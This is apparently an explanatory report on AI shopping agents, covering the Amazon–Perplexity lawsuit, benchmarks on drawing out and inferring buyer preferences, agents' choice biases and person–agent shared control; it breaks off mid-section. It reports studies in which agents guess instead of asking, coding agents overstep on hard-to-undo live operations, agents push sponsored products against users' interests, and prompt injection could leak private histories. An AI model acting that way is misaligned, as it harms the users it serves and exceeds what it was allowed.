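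On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how this law applies to AI agents (Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). The judges accepted Perplexity's main point and concluded that the user, with the assistant's help, is probably the one who accesses Amazon's computers. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

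The court limited its ruling to the facts then before it and set no general rule for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. It reasoned in part that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers, according to a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). An agent that reorders coffee every month with nobody at the computer would fit that description less well, and another court might treat it differently.

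Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (quoted in MLex (2026)). The court refused on 10 September, and the lawsuit continued in the district court.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Customers agree to Amazon's conditions of use when they shop there, and Amazon says those conditions prohibit unauthorised agents. This argument may get around the August ruling, because it does not depend on whether it is Perplexity or the customer who "accesses" the site.

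Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the sites where Muse would shop. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that its agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. The August ruling did not require Amazon to admit agents, so customers who send Muse to the store now see a pop-up about unauthorised AI agents and have to do the shopping themselves.

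## Finding out what the user has not said

If a buyer who drinks decaf asks an agent for ground coffee under $15, the request is underspecified because it omits a preference that changes which bag is right. Even on a site that allows agents, the agent can't find that preference on the page. It can ask the buyer, look for clues in their past orders, or guess.

### Why people leave things out

Buyers leave out some preferences because they seem too obvious to mention. A person who has drunk nothing but decaf for ten years may forget that "coffee" means regular coffee to most people. Other buyers don't know the options. Someone with their first French press may never have heard that it needs a coarse grind, so asking them which grind they want won't get a useful answer. Buyers discover some other preferences only when they see a wrong choice. For example, a buyer might realise that they can't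 stand flavoured coffee only after the agent puts a hazelnut-flavoured bag in the cart.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, sorted product features by whether a person needs a plain question, some examples or a technical explanation to form a preference. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% wanted examples for some features and explanations for others. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after getting examples and in 75% after getting an explanation.

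The study was small, and nobody bought a sweater. Some people may also have looked at the examples they were offered out of curiosity. Still, most tests of agents assume that users can answer every question about what they want, and none of these 25 people could.

### Ignoring a requirement and never hearing of it

Asking the user would help an agent that was never told about the decaf, but an agent that buys a $17 bag despite the $15 limit needs to check its choice against the request.

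Du, Li and Zhang (2026), in *EComAgentBench*, kept the two kinds of failure apart. Their 662 shopping tasks use real Amazon products, and each has about ten requirements. Some are in the request, some are in a customer profile that the agent can open, and the agent learns the rest only by asking the right question. The agents worked through search tools instead of a browser, so awkward web pages could not cause any of the failures. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of seven models, recommending a suitable product in 57.1% of tasks. GPT-5.4 managed 47.0%, but it met the most individual requirements:

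| Where the requirement was | Number of requirements | Met by GPT-5.4 | Missed by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | 3,993 | 88.1% | About 475 |
| In the customer profile | 1,326 | 69.8% | About 400 |
| Available only by asking | 1,326 | 70.9% | About 386 |

Hidden requirements were harder to meet, but there were fewer of them. Over a third of GPT-5.4's misses concerned something in the request, and nearly a third concerned the profile, which almost every model opened. Asking better questions could therefore have fixed only about 31% of the misses.

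Many of the requirements the models missed may have been ones the customer only implied. The seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy on tasks with at most one implied requirement and 27.2% on tasks with three or more. Adding requirements that the customer stated outright did not have this effect.

An agent can also meet a hidden requirement without finding out about it, because a product that fits everything the agent knows will often fit the rest. Opus asked the customer a question in no more than a fifth of the tasks, yet it met 68.6% of the requirements that only a question would reveal. GPT-5.4 asked in every task and did only slightly better.

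A web agent can often succeed by guessing what the user wants. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave four models 28 ambiguous web requests, along with images from the user's point of view. The models picked the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78 runs, at least two items still matched the information the agent had when it chose. It had received a clarifying answer in only three. An agent that chose randomly between two items would be right half the time, so its owner might get several wrong orders before noticing that it never asks for clarification.

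### Visa's shopping test

In November 2026 the payments company Visa published a benchmark that counts lucky guesses as failures. Each of 22 models from 12 AI developers attempted 15 shopping scenarios three times, for 990 runs in total (Visa, 2026). The products were a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026). Another AI agent played the customer and volunteered only some of the needs on its list.

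In one scenario, the customer wants a television, says a relative recommended a brand, and mentions a membership with a supplier. The shopping agent has to find out the budget and several technical needs, including a picture format for family videos and features for gaming. To pass, it must uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which may be to buy nothing.

| Group | Runs passed |
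|---|---|
| All 22 models | 57.2% |
| Best models | 82.2% |
| Worst model | 28.9% |
| Five models that cost most to run | 67.1% |
| Five models that cost least to run | 50.2% |
| Five models that uncovered the most needs | 70.2% |
| Five models that uncovered the fewest needs | 44.4% |

Roberts reports that agents from Google and Meta tied for first place, with a Claude agent third at 76% and an OpenAI agent sixth at 64%. With 45 runs per model, the margin of error on the top score is about 11 percentage points, so the top three could easily change places if the test were repeated. More expensive models generally did better, but the five most expensive still failed a third of their runs.

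The models were also inconsistent. They passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time, so an agent that finds a customer the right television once may not do so again. If every run had the same independent chance of passing, the figure would be 19%. The higher rate means that some models were dependable in some scenarios.

Failed runs that ended in a purchase made up 54% of failures and about 23% of all runs. Some of these purchases may have been suitable, because an agent also failed if it bought a suitable product without uncovering every need. This rule also creates part of the gap in pass rates between the models that uncovered the most needs and those that uncovered the fewest.

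Visa announced slightly lower figures in Taiwan a week later, including an overall pass rate of 56.6%, according to 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*. The difference is about six runs.

Visa has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells services meant to make purchases by AI agents trustworthy. Evidence that agents make mistakes could help sell those services, though Visa would also profit if people trusted agents with more of their shopping. Still, the company published a benchmark result that did not suit its chief product and strategy officer, who had written two months earlier that AI could "find products and navigate digital commerce quite well today" (Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*).

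The simulated customer is a bigger reason for caution. It has a fixed list of needs, while a real shopper may not know what they need, may change their mind or may get tired of questions. But a real shopper could also refuse a bad suggestion. Visa invites the public to take the same test but reported no human pass rate, so its figures don't show whether a shop assistant would do better.

### Drawing out preferences over several turns

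In the summer of 2025, *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues) tested the same skill on travel planning. GPT-4o played a traveller who at first gave only basic facts, such as the dates and whether they needed a hotel. The traveller hinted at a preference, without stating it, when the agent asked about the right subject or when the conversation had gone several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wanted a direct flight would mention a tightly packed schedule.

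The agent then picked each part of the trip, such as a flight or hotel, from a prepared list. The best option earned 1 point, any other suitable option 0.8 and an unsuitable one 0. In a second version of the test, the agent could submit several options for each part, and only the best of them counted.

| Model | Score with one option | Preferences uncovered | Score with several options | Preferences uncovered |
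|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27.3% | 0.710 | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 29.7% | 0.673 | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.307 | 34.3% | 0.612 | 42.2% |

GPT-4o's score more than doubled in the second version even though it learned only about half as much about the traveller. It scored higher by covering more possibilities, which does not help someone who needs one hotel room. In the first version, about 82% of GPT-4o's searches were valid, but only 28% of its messages to the traveller touched on a real preference. Longer conversations did not reliably raise scores, because the models often repeated themselves or went off topic.

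All 11 models in UserBench date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so its scores say little about the agents of late 2026. A successor, *AcCoRD* (2026), came out in August 2026. It builds on UserBench's travel tasks and adds online shopping, with 100 scenarios for each. Its simulated users have four kinds of preference, which the coffee order can illustrate:

- Unspoken: the buyer wants decaf but hasn't said so.
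- Flexible: the buyer would like organic coffee but would accept ordinary coffee.
- Unachievable: the buyer wants a brand that is out of stock, and the agent has to negotiate a substitute.
- Triggered: the buyer first hears of water-processed decaf when the agent mentions a bag of it, and then wants it.

The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all the preferences less than 30% of the time. That model dates from autumn 2025, so its score is also out of date. The models handled unspoken preferences fairly well but had the most trouble with unachievable and triggered ones. Telling them to consider at each step whether they were unsure, and to decide whether to ask or act, did not improve the results.

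A single question at the start can't uncover triggered preferences, because the buyer hasn't formed them yet. The agent has to come back with some real options and describe them well enough for the buyer to react. That takes two short exchanges instead of one, but the buyer still doesn't have to watch the browser in between.

Saracay and colleagues measured how much an uninformed user lowers success. In their test, an agent talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns, then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The shopper becomes aware of a preference only if the agent asks the right question, shows a suitable example or explains the feature. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received every preference at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to draw the preferences out, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% with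 clothes, films or books.

Searching was not the main difficulty. In some failed runs the right item was among the five recommendations, but the agent had left out or misdescribed the features that mattered, so the shopper chose another.

### Instructions from real people

Simulated users write tidy messages. For *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues recorded how real people talk to an assistant. Ten people at an American university, averaging 20 years old, each spent 40 minutes telling an experimenter what to do on a computer. They had open-ended jobs such as buying an outfit for a formal event or planning five days in Japan. The recordings contain 1,885 spoken instructions in 107 tasks on 66 websites.

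The instructions make sense only in context. One person said "Click on the cheapest one", asked to see the reviews, and then wanted to go back and pick the product to its right. To follow the last step, an assistant has to remember which product was the cheapest and where it was on the earlier page. People also changed their minds after reading reviews. Some spelled out how to choose the dates for a flight, then later gave just one short instruction for a hotel because the experimenter already knew the routine.

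Ye and colleagues gave models the transcribed instructions, a screenshot and a written record of earlier steps, and checked whether they clicked in the right place. A task counted as a success only if every click was right. The best performer, OpenAI's o3 paired with a separate model that located items on the screen, got 76.7% of individual steps right but completed only 14.0% of tasks, which average about 18 instructions each. The human operator completed 93.4%.

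In 56.7% of its errors, o3 misidentified the item the person meant. One person had opened two search results in new tabs and asked to look at "the first one we just opened". o3 chose the first search result instead of the first new tab. In the other 43.3%, o3 identified the right item, but the second model clicked in the wrong place.

All the models are from 2025 or earlier. Leading agents now make few clicking errors when the harness works properly, so a rerun with current models would probably remove most of the second group of errors. It's harder to say how many of the misunderstandings would remain. The test also used recorded pages and did not allow the agent to reply, so a model unsure which "first one" the person meant could not ask.

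### When a question is worth asking

The rule for approvals at the checkout also works for questions asked beforehand, which can prevent a mistake instead of catching it. The agent should ask if the chance of a wrong choice, $p$, times the cost of a wrong purchase, $L$, exceeds the cost of the question, $c$:

$p L > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}$

If a wrong purchase costs $40 and a question costs $1 of attention, the agent should ask when its doubt exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. At 10% doubt, a question costs $1 and saves $4 on average.

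An agent needs to ask about a missing fact only if the answer could change its choice. For example, if the buyer wants to spend less than $15 and every bag of coffee in the shop under that price is decaf, the agent does not need to ask whether the buyer drinks decaf.

The formula also assumes that the user can answer. If asking yields a useful answer only a fraction $q$ of the time, the threshold rises to $c/(qL)$. In the sweater study, an explanation produced a preference in 75% of cases, which would put the threshold at 3.3%. For someone who has never heard of grind sizes, $q$ is close to zero, so just asking which grind they want is a waste of time, however unsure the agent is. The agent would do better to explain that a French press needs coarse coffee and ask whether the buyer has one.

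Agents find the rule hard to follow because they have to know their own doubt. A threshold of 2.5% requires an agent to tell a 1% doubt from a 5% doubt, and misjudging in one direction is much more expensive than in the other:

- An agent with a 20% chance of being wrong that puts it at 1% stays silent. That costs the user an average of $0.20 \times 40 - 1 = 7$ dollars per purchase.
- An agent with a 1% chance of being wrong that puts it at 20% asks a needless question. That costs the user $1 - 0.01 \times 40 = 0.60$, or 60 cents.

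Recent agents mostly seem to make the more harmful mistake of guessing when they should ask. Agents guessed in *EgoUseBench*, and *iPrefBench* (2026) found that even the best phone agent obtained just 44.3% of the information it could get only by asking the user.

But training an agent to always ask won't fix this, so a good test needs complete requests as well as vague ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does this by removing details from some shopping requests and leaving others intact, to see whether an agent can tell them apart.

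The agent also has to judge how much harm a mistake would do, because it should ask the user more readily as the stakes rise. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 tasks in running software systems, with instructions that left out important details. The agents guessed when it was unclear what they should act on. They were barely more careful when the possible damage was greater, and they overstepped most often on live operations that are hard to undo. Shopping agents might behave differently, but these results suggest that developers shouldn't count on a model to become more cautious when more money is at stake.

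The attention that questions take from the user also adds up. Saracay and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions. If each took $1 worth of attention, nine would take $9 worth to protect a $40 purchase, and the ninth probably annoys people more than the first.

Judging each question separately can also leave a lot of risk in place. Suppose an agent has ten separate doubts about a bag of coffee, each with a 1% chance of making it the wrong bag. None of them reaches the 2.5% threshold, so the agent asks nothing. But the chance that at least one doubt is justified is

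$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$

or 9.6%, which means an average loss of about $3.80. Asking ten questions would cost $10. It would be cheaper to show the buyer the chosen bag with a short list of assumptions (decaf, coarse grind, unflavoured, delivered by Friday) and ask whether anything is wrong. If reading the list costs $2 of attention and catches most mistakes, it pays for itself.

The timing of a question also affects its value. In the shopping tasks that Du and colleagues built, GPT-5.4 asked its first question almost immediately, before it could know which differences between products would matter. Opus usually searched first and, if it asked at all, asked more than halfway through. Opus made recommendations in 84.6% of tasks, compared with 99.4% for GPT-5.4. Neither approach had a clear advantage on hidden requirements. An agent could combine them by asking for the budget at the start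 and waiting to ask about details until it has a few candidates to show.

An answer can also be useful in later tasks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tests web agents that choose questions partly for this reason. If a buyer orders coffee every month, one answer about decaf could prevent a mistake in every future order. The agent therefore needs less doubt to justify asking, provided that it remembers the answer.

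## Learning preferences from past behaviour and choosing among offers

An agent may not need to ask about decaf even once, if it can work out the preference from what the buyer has already said or done. It has four main places to look:

- A stored profile that the buyer writes or approves, like the preferred airlines people could save in Operator. A profile is easy to correct, but it contains only what the buyer thought to include.
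- Earlier conversations. The buyer may have mentioned a French press while asking for a recipe.
- Purchase and browsing records. These can reveal habits the buyer has never put into words, but the agent has to interpret them.
- Corrections during a task. If the buyer swaps an espresso grind for a coarse one, the agent learns both what was wrong and what would have been right. Corrections can also help predict when the buyer will want to step in again.

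### An early test with Amazon records

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Empowered Personalized Web Agents*, built a benchmark called PersonalWAB from the purchases and reviews of 1,000 Amazon customers. The oldest 80% of each customer's records served as history, and the newest 10% supplied the test tasks. A language model wrote requests for products the customer had really bought and liked, and the agent had to find them using functions such as "search" instead of web pages. If the right product came in place $r$ on a list of ten, the agent scored

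$1 - \frac{r-1}{10}$

and it scored zero if the product was missing. The agent also wrote reviews for the customer, which scored higher the more they resembled the customer's real ones.

Showing GPT-4o the most relevant past purchases barely changed its average score, which was 0.356 with them and 0.355 without. It did slightly worse on searches when shown them, partly because it sometimes called the wrong function.

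Cai and colleagues then trained a small open model to use the records. Their method, PUMA, finds similar past purchases and keeps only the details relevant to the task, such as title, category, price and store for a search. It raised the average score to 0.406, but most of the gain came from writing reviews that sounded more like the customer, which probably matters less to a shopper than getting the right product. The search score rose only from 0.647 to 0.652.

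### From browsing history to a choice

Newer systems summarise a person's habits as well as looking up similar purchases. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, PACMEM, on live websites with 100 invented users. An agent created each user's browsing history by acting out each preference in several sessions, for example by choosing the same genre of book each time. The test request then referred to the preference without stating it, for example by asking for a book in the user's usual genre.

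For the coffee buyer, PACMEM would work like this:

1. **Record.** The software saves the pages the buyer visits and what they do there. It splits this record wherever the buyer changes activity and groups related pieces into episodes, such as an order of decaf on 3 May.
2. **Infer.** It puts similar episodes together, and a language model writes a note about each group, such as "usually buys coarse-ground decaf".
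3. **Retrieve.** When the buyer asks for coffee, the software looks for the episodes and notes closest in meaning to the request. A language model then picks the most useful ones.
4. **Apply.** The agent receives these with the request and uses them to search, filter and choose.

Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 62.7% of the single-site tasks that depended on an unstated preference when it used PACMEM, and none without any history. GPT-5.4 mini also completed none without history, but it reached a page that fitted the literal request about 80% of the time, so checking only the literal request would have missed most of these failures.

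The best completion rate on tasks involving two or three sites was 26.4%. Success also fell as histories grew longer, so extra records can make the relevant ones harder to find.

### Where the preference gets lost

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 480 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and a map site. Each of ten invented users had twelve recorded sessions, and each session showed a different preference. The requests gave no sign that anything was missing. For example, a user whose history showed a preference for cycling might just ask how long a journey would take.

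The system retrieved two sessions, and GPT-5 nano, a small model, inferred a preference from the screenshots. The table shows how Gemini 3 Pro performed with different amounts of help.

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 7.7% |
| Past sessions from which to infer the preference | 15.6% |
| A written profile with all the user's preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the preference that mattered for the task | 82.9% |

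The sessions contained enough information for a person to work out the preference. Two people who looked at 60 of them identified the right preference 85.8% of the time on average. The system also retrieved the right session for 71.9% of tasks, but Gemini acted in line with the user's preference in only 27.7% of runs. A common mistake was to confuse a habit of filtering products with a habit of sorting them. Even when Gemini followed the right preference, it completed only 47.4% of tasks, because it got stuck in loops, missed clicks or failed to stop at the right time.

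A stronger model than GPT-5 nano might infer preferences much better. There was also less evidence than in PersonaTrail, where each preference appeared in several sessions and the request pointed to the user's habits. These differences may explain much of the gap between 15.6% and 62.7%.

### When the record misleads

Yang and colleagues gave each user one stable preference per subject, but real records are messier:

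- They can be old. Someone who switched to decaf last month may have ten years of regular coffee in their order history.
- They can be sparse. The PersonalWAB test customers had an average of 38 past purchases or reviews, spread over five product categories.
- They can include purchases for other people. An order for hazelnut coffee may not show that it was a present for an aunt.
- They can mix occasions. The buyer may drink decaf alone but serve regular coffee to guests. *Orion*, a personalised web agent, tries to deal with this by separating long-term preferences from those that belong to a particular situation.

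An overconfident agent would treat a few purchases as a firm rule. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a rough idea of how much they prove. If the buyer chose decaf in all $n$ past orders and the agent knows nothing else, the chance that they want decaf again is

$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$

or 67% after one order and 92% after ten. In the earlier example of a $40 purchase, a question was worth asking when the agent's doubt exceeded 2.5%. The buyer would have to order decaf 38 times in a row before the doubt fell that low. Coffee habits are steadier than the formula assumes, so fewer orders would probably be enough, but one or two would not.

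Shin and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong history by swapping histories between users with opposing preferences. Gemini's success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as with no history. A wrong history could be worse than none where a default guess is usually right. For example, an agent that knows nothing about a buyer would probably choose regular coffee, which suits most people, while one with somebody else's history might choose decaf.

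### What the agent picks when it doesn't know

If neither the buyer nor the records show which product the buyer would prefer, the agent still has to pick something, as many agents did in Visa's shopping test. Its choice then depends on its own habits. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues measured these habits in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), using a mock shop that displayed eight products at a time. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels to separate the effect of each change from the appeal of the product itself.

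They then estimated a score $U_j$ for each product, from which the chance that the agent picks it follows:

$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score. This multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by $e^{1.06} \approx 2.9$, which raises a 10% chance to 24.3%. The table shows how other changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The last row is calculated from the study's price estimates.

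| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

Preferring cheaper and better-rated products is a sensible default, but favouring products because of their position on the page is harder to justify. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini, the seller could raise it by only about 17%. The best position also varied by model, and Claude favoured the middle of the top row over the top left corner.

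Telling the agents to ignore position did little to stop this, and the bias also appeared when they chose from a plain text list. Telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained, so a stated preference can override only some of an agent's habits.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft Research, simulated a market in which customers' agents received proposals from businesses one at a time. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time. GPT-4.1 showed the most variety, but in a search for a contractor it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. When a later proposal is better, a business can win by replying quickly instead of offering a better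 price.

### Do newer models choose better?

Those models are all old now, but on a later poster, Besbes and colleagues reported similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The shop's endorsement still helped a product, a "Sponsored" label hurt it, and the effect of position differed between models.

Position bias may weaken when agents reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did and were less put off by a low rank. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mainly at low reasoning effort, so a company that reduces the effort to save money may make the bias worse.

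Differences between models' preferences are less likely to disappear. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between real New York hotels, with no instructions about what the guest wanted. Five small open models chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time. The rest compared the hotels but differed in what they would pay more for. On identical choices between two hotels, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393.

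Kireyev calculated how much extra each model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale. If $\beta_r$ is the weight a model gives to the review score and $\beta_p$ the weight it gives to the logarithm of the price, then for a $250 room the amount is

$\frac{\beta_r}{|\beta_p|} \times 250 \text{ dollars}$

It came to $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Published estimates for people reach about $61, though those studies used different methods, and the models' figures changed with the wording of the prompt. More capable models chose more consistently but did not favour either price or quality more strongly. A company that switches to a smaller model to cut costs could therefore change what its customers buy.

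Sponsorship can also influence agents more than the label experiment suggests. According to Gadget Review's *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers*, researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested how 23 models behaved when the user's interests conflicted with the platform's profits. Fifteen recommended expensive sponsored options over cheaper ones that suited the user better. An agent that penalises adverts on a neutral page may still favour a sponsor when the platform stands to gain.

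A confident recommendation does not mean that a model would recommend the same product again. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. But repeating the same request changed the recommended products.

### The privacy cost

Better information about the buyer would limit these habits, but much of it is private. A browsing history that shows what someone likes to buy can also expose an illness, a religion or a job search. Yang and colleagues cited the risks of collecting real histories as a reason for using invented users. Prompt injection could also make the agent reveal this information.

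One compromise is to keep the notes about a person's preferences and delete the episodes they came from. Yang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this lowers performance. Gemini 3 Flash completed 45.3% of the tasks that depended on a preference when it used both the notes and the episodes, and 36.5% when it used only the notes. Its success at finding a page the user had visited before fell much further, from 62.5% to 28.9%. A buyer who only wants the right coffee might accept that loss, but a note such as "buys diabetic food" is still sensitive.

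In Shin and colleagues' test, a short written profile worked far better than recordings of the user's browsing, so more personal data does not always produce a better guess about what the user wants. A buyer who knows what coffee they like and keeps a few lines about it up to date may get better service than one who hands over years of browsing history.

### Asking or inferring

Inferring preferences works best for routine purchases with a long, consistent record. The buyer doesn't have to answer questions, the agent can work while they sleep, and the records may show a preference they couldn't have described. Asking the buyer is better for expensive purchases, unfamiliar products and unusual occasions, when past behaviour is a poor guide.

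Shin and colleagues come closest to comparing the two, although their agents never asked a question. A correct answer to the right question would have given Gemini the same information as in the 82.9% condition. In the sweater study, people could state a preference in 75% of cases after an explanation. If asking worked that often, and the agent otherwise knew nothing, its success rate would be about

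$0.75 \times 82.9 + 0.25 \times 7.7 \approx 64\%$

or four times the rate it achieved by inferring. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the agent knows what to ask. But the estimate would have to be far too high before inferring came out ahead on these tasks.

The two methods can also help each other. In a second version of PersonalWAB, agents could make several attempts and get feedback from a simulated customer. In this version, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.355 to 0.358 without past purchases, and from 0.356 to 0.383 with the relevant ones. Some of the extra gain may have come from trying more often, since the agent took an average of 3.6 steps with the records and 2.3 without. Visa's test also used a simulated customer, and a real shopper's feedback might be less precise.

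For the coffee order, the agent could check its guess by asking, "Coarse-ground decaf again?" The buyer can answer in one word, even if they have forgotten what the grind is called. If they want regular coffee this time because guests are coming, the agent can buy it without changing the profile.

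## Sharing control of a task between person and agent

When the agent asks "Coarse-ground decaf again?", the buyer's answer tells it which bag to buy but doesn't help if it then gets stuck on the address form. In collaborative mode, the buyer can correct the address and return control of the browser to the agent. Researchers have built several tools for sharing a task this way, which differ in who acts by default, when the other party can step in, and how each learns what the other has done.

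### How CowPilot passes control back and forth

CowPilot, the Carnegie Mellon tool, runs as an extension in the Chrome browser. On the coffee order, it would work like this:

1. The agent picks an action, such as opening a bag's product page. CowPilot highlights the link and shows the agent's reason for choosing it.
2. The buyer has up to five seconds to object. If the buyer does nothing, CowPilot performs the action and the agent suggests the next one.
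3. If the buyer spots a mistake, they pause the agent and use the page themselves. CowPilot records their clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movements.
4. GPT-4o cleans up the recording. It merges keystrokes into a single typing action, drops repeated or aimless movements, and describes each remaining action in a few words.
5. The buyer presses "resume". The agent receives the buyer's actions along with its own earlier ones and suggests what to do next.

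The buyer can step in as often as they like. In the formula for the agent's loop, the history $a_{0:t-1}$ now contains actions by both parties, and either can choose $a_t$. Without the buyer's actions in its history, the agent might repeat a step or undo a correction.

In an example from CowPilot, an agent on a forum site opened the list of forums but couldn't find the one about space. A person opened that forum, and the agent then found the requested post and went to its comments.

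### CowPilot's results

The researchers tested CowPilot on 27 WebArena tasks with two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The step and intervention figures are averages per task.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps | Person's steps | Interventions | Tasks the agent finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
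| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Person and Llama 8B | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 5% |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

With GPT-4o, the person took on average 1.14 of the 7.50 steps, or 15.2%. A typical intervention lasted one or two steps. With Llama, the person took 47% of the steps and still completed fewer tasks than when working alone.

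The last column counts tasks in which the agent took the final step. The CowPilot paper concludes from it that the agent drives up to half of the successes, but the final step is a poor measure of who did the work. The column leaves out a task if the agent makes nine of ten clicks and the person makes the last. It also counts any task the agent finishes, even if the person had to rescue it twice along the way.

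### Does the pair beat the person?

It isn't surprising that the pair did better than GPT-4o alone. A person who can take over at any time can do the whole task if necessary, so the pair's success depends mainly on whether the person notices the agent's mistakes. If the people in this study spoiled none of the runs that the agent would have completed, they rescued

$\frac{0.95 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} \approx 0.90$

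or about 90% of the others.

The comparison with a person working alone matters more, and here the evidence is thin. Three of the paper's authors were the users, so each setting had at most $27 \times 3 = 81$ runs. The pair would have completed about 77 of them and the person alone about 72, a difference of five. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{81} + \frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{81}} \approx 0.042$

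or 4.2 percentage points. The six-point lead is only 1.4 times that, so chance could easily explain it. The same goes for the eight points by which the person with Llama fell behind the person alone. These are rough calculations, because the same three people repeated the same tasks.

CowPilot probably also benefited from being tested by its own developers, who knew how it worked and what mistakes to expect. They also acknowledge that the order of the settings may have affected the comparison between the agent alone and the pair, since someone who has just watched an agent fail at a task knows what to look out for. CowPilot uses the agent's own report of whether it succeeded unless the user overrides it, which gives the user some influence over the score.

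The researchers counted steps but did not measure time. A person who makes one click instead of ten saves little time if they spend the whole task watching the agent. If each of the agent's 6.36 suggestions stays on the screen for the full five seconds, the person waits about 32 seconds, plus the model's processing time. Someone who takes three seconds per step could do the task by hand in about 30 seconds.

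Supervising an agent is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Still, in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, although they paid less attention to the parts of the page the agent wasn't using.

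Both of CowPilot's models date from 2024. A current agent would make fewer mistakes, so a person would have less to add. If an agent fails 10 tasks in 100 instead of 52, someone watching all 100 can rescue at most 10.

The study shows that a person can rescue a mediocre agent with about one action per task, and that the agent can often continue from where the person stops. The 47-point gain over GPT-4o alone is far too large to be chance, even on 27 tasks. The number of steps the person avoids depends heavily on the agent, since Llama needed almost four times as many human steps as GPT-4o.

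People mostly stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something plainly wrong, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order. A wrong delivery date is much harder to spot in five seconds. The CowPilot researchers call the need for constant watching a limitation and want later versions to involve the person only at critical steps. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people differ consistently in when they step in and whether they hand control back, so three authors can't represent all users.

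### Planning together and approving actions

Microsoft's open-source prototype Magentic-UI tries to reduce the need for watching. It moves some of the person's work to the start of the task and some to the riskiest steps. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe three main ways of sharing control:

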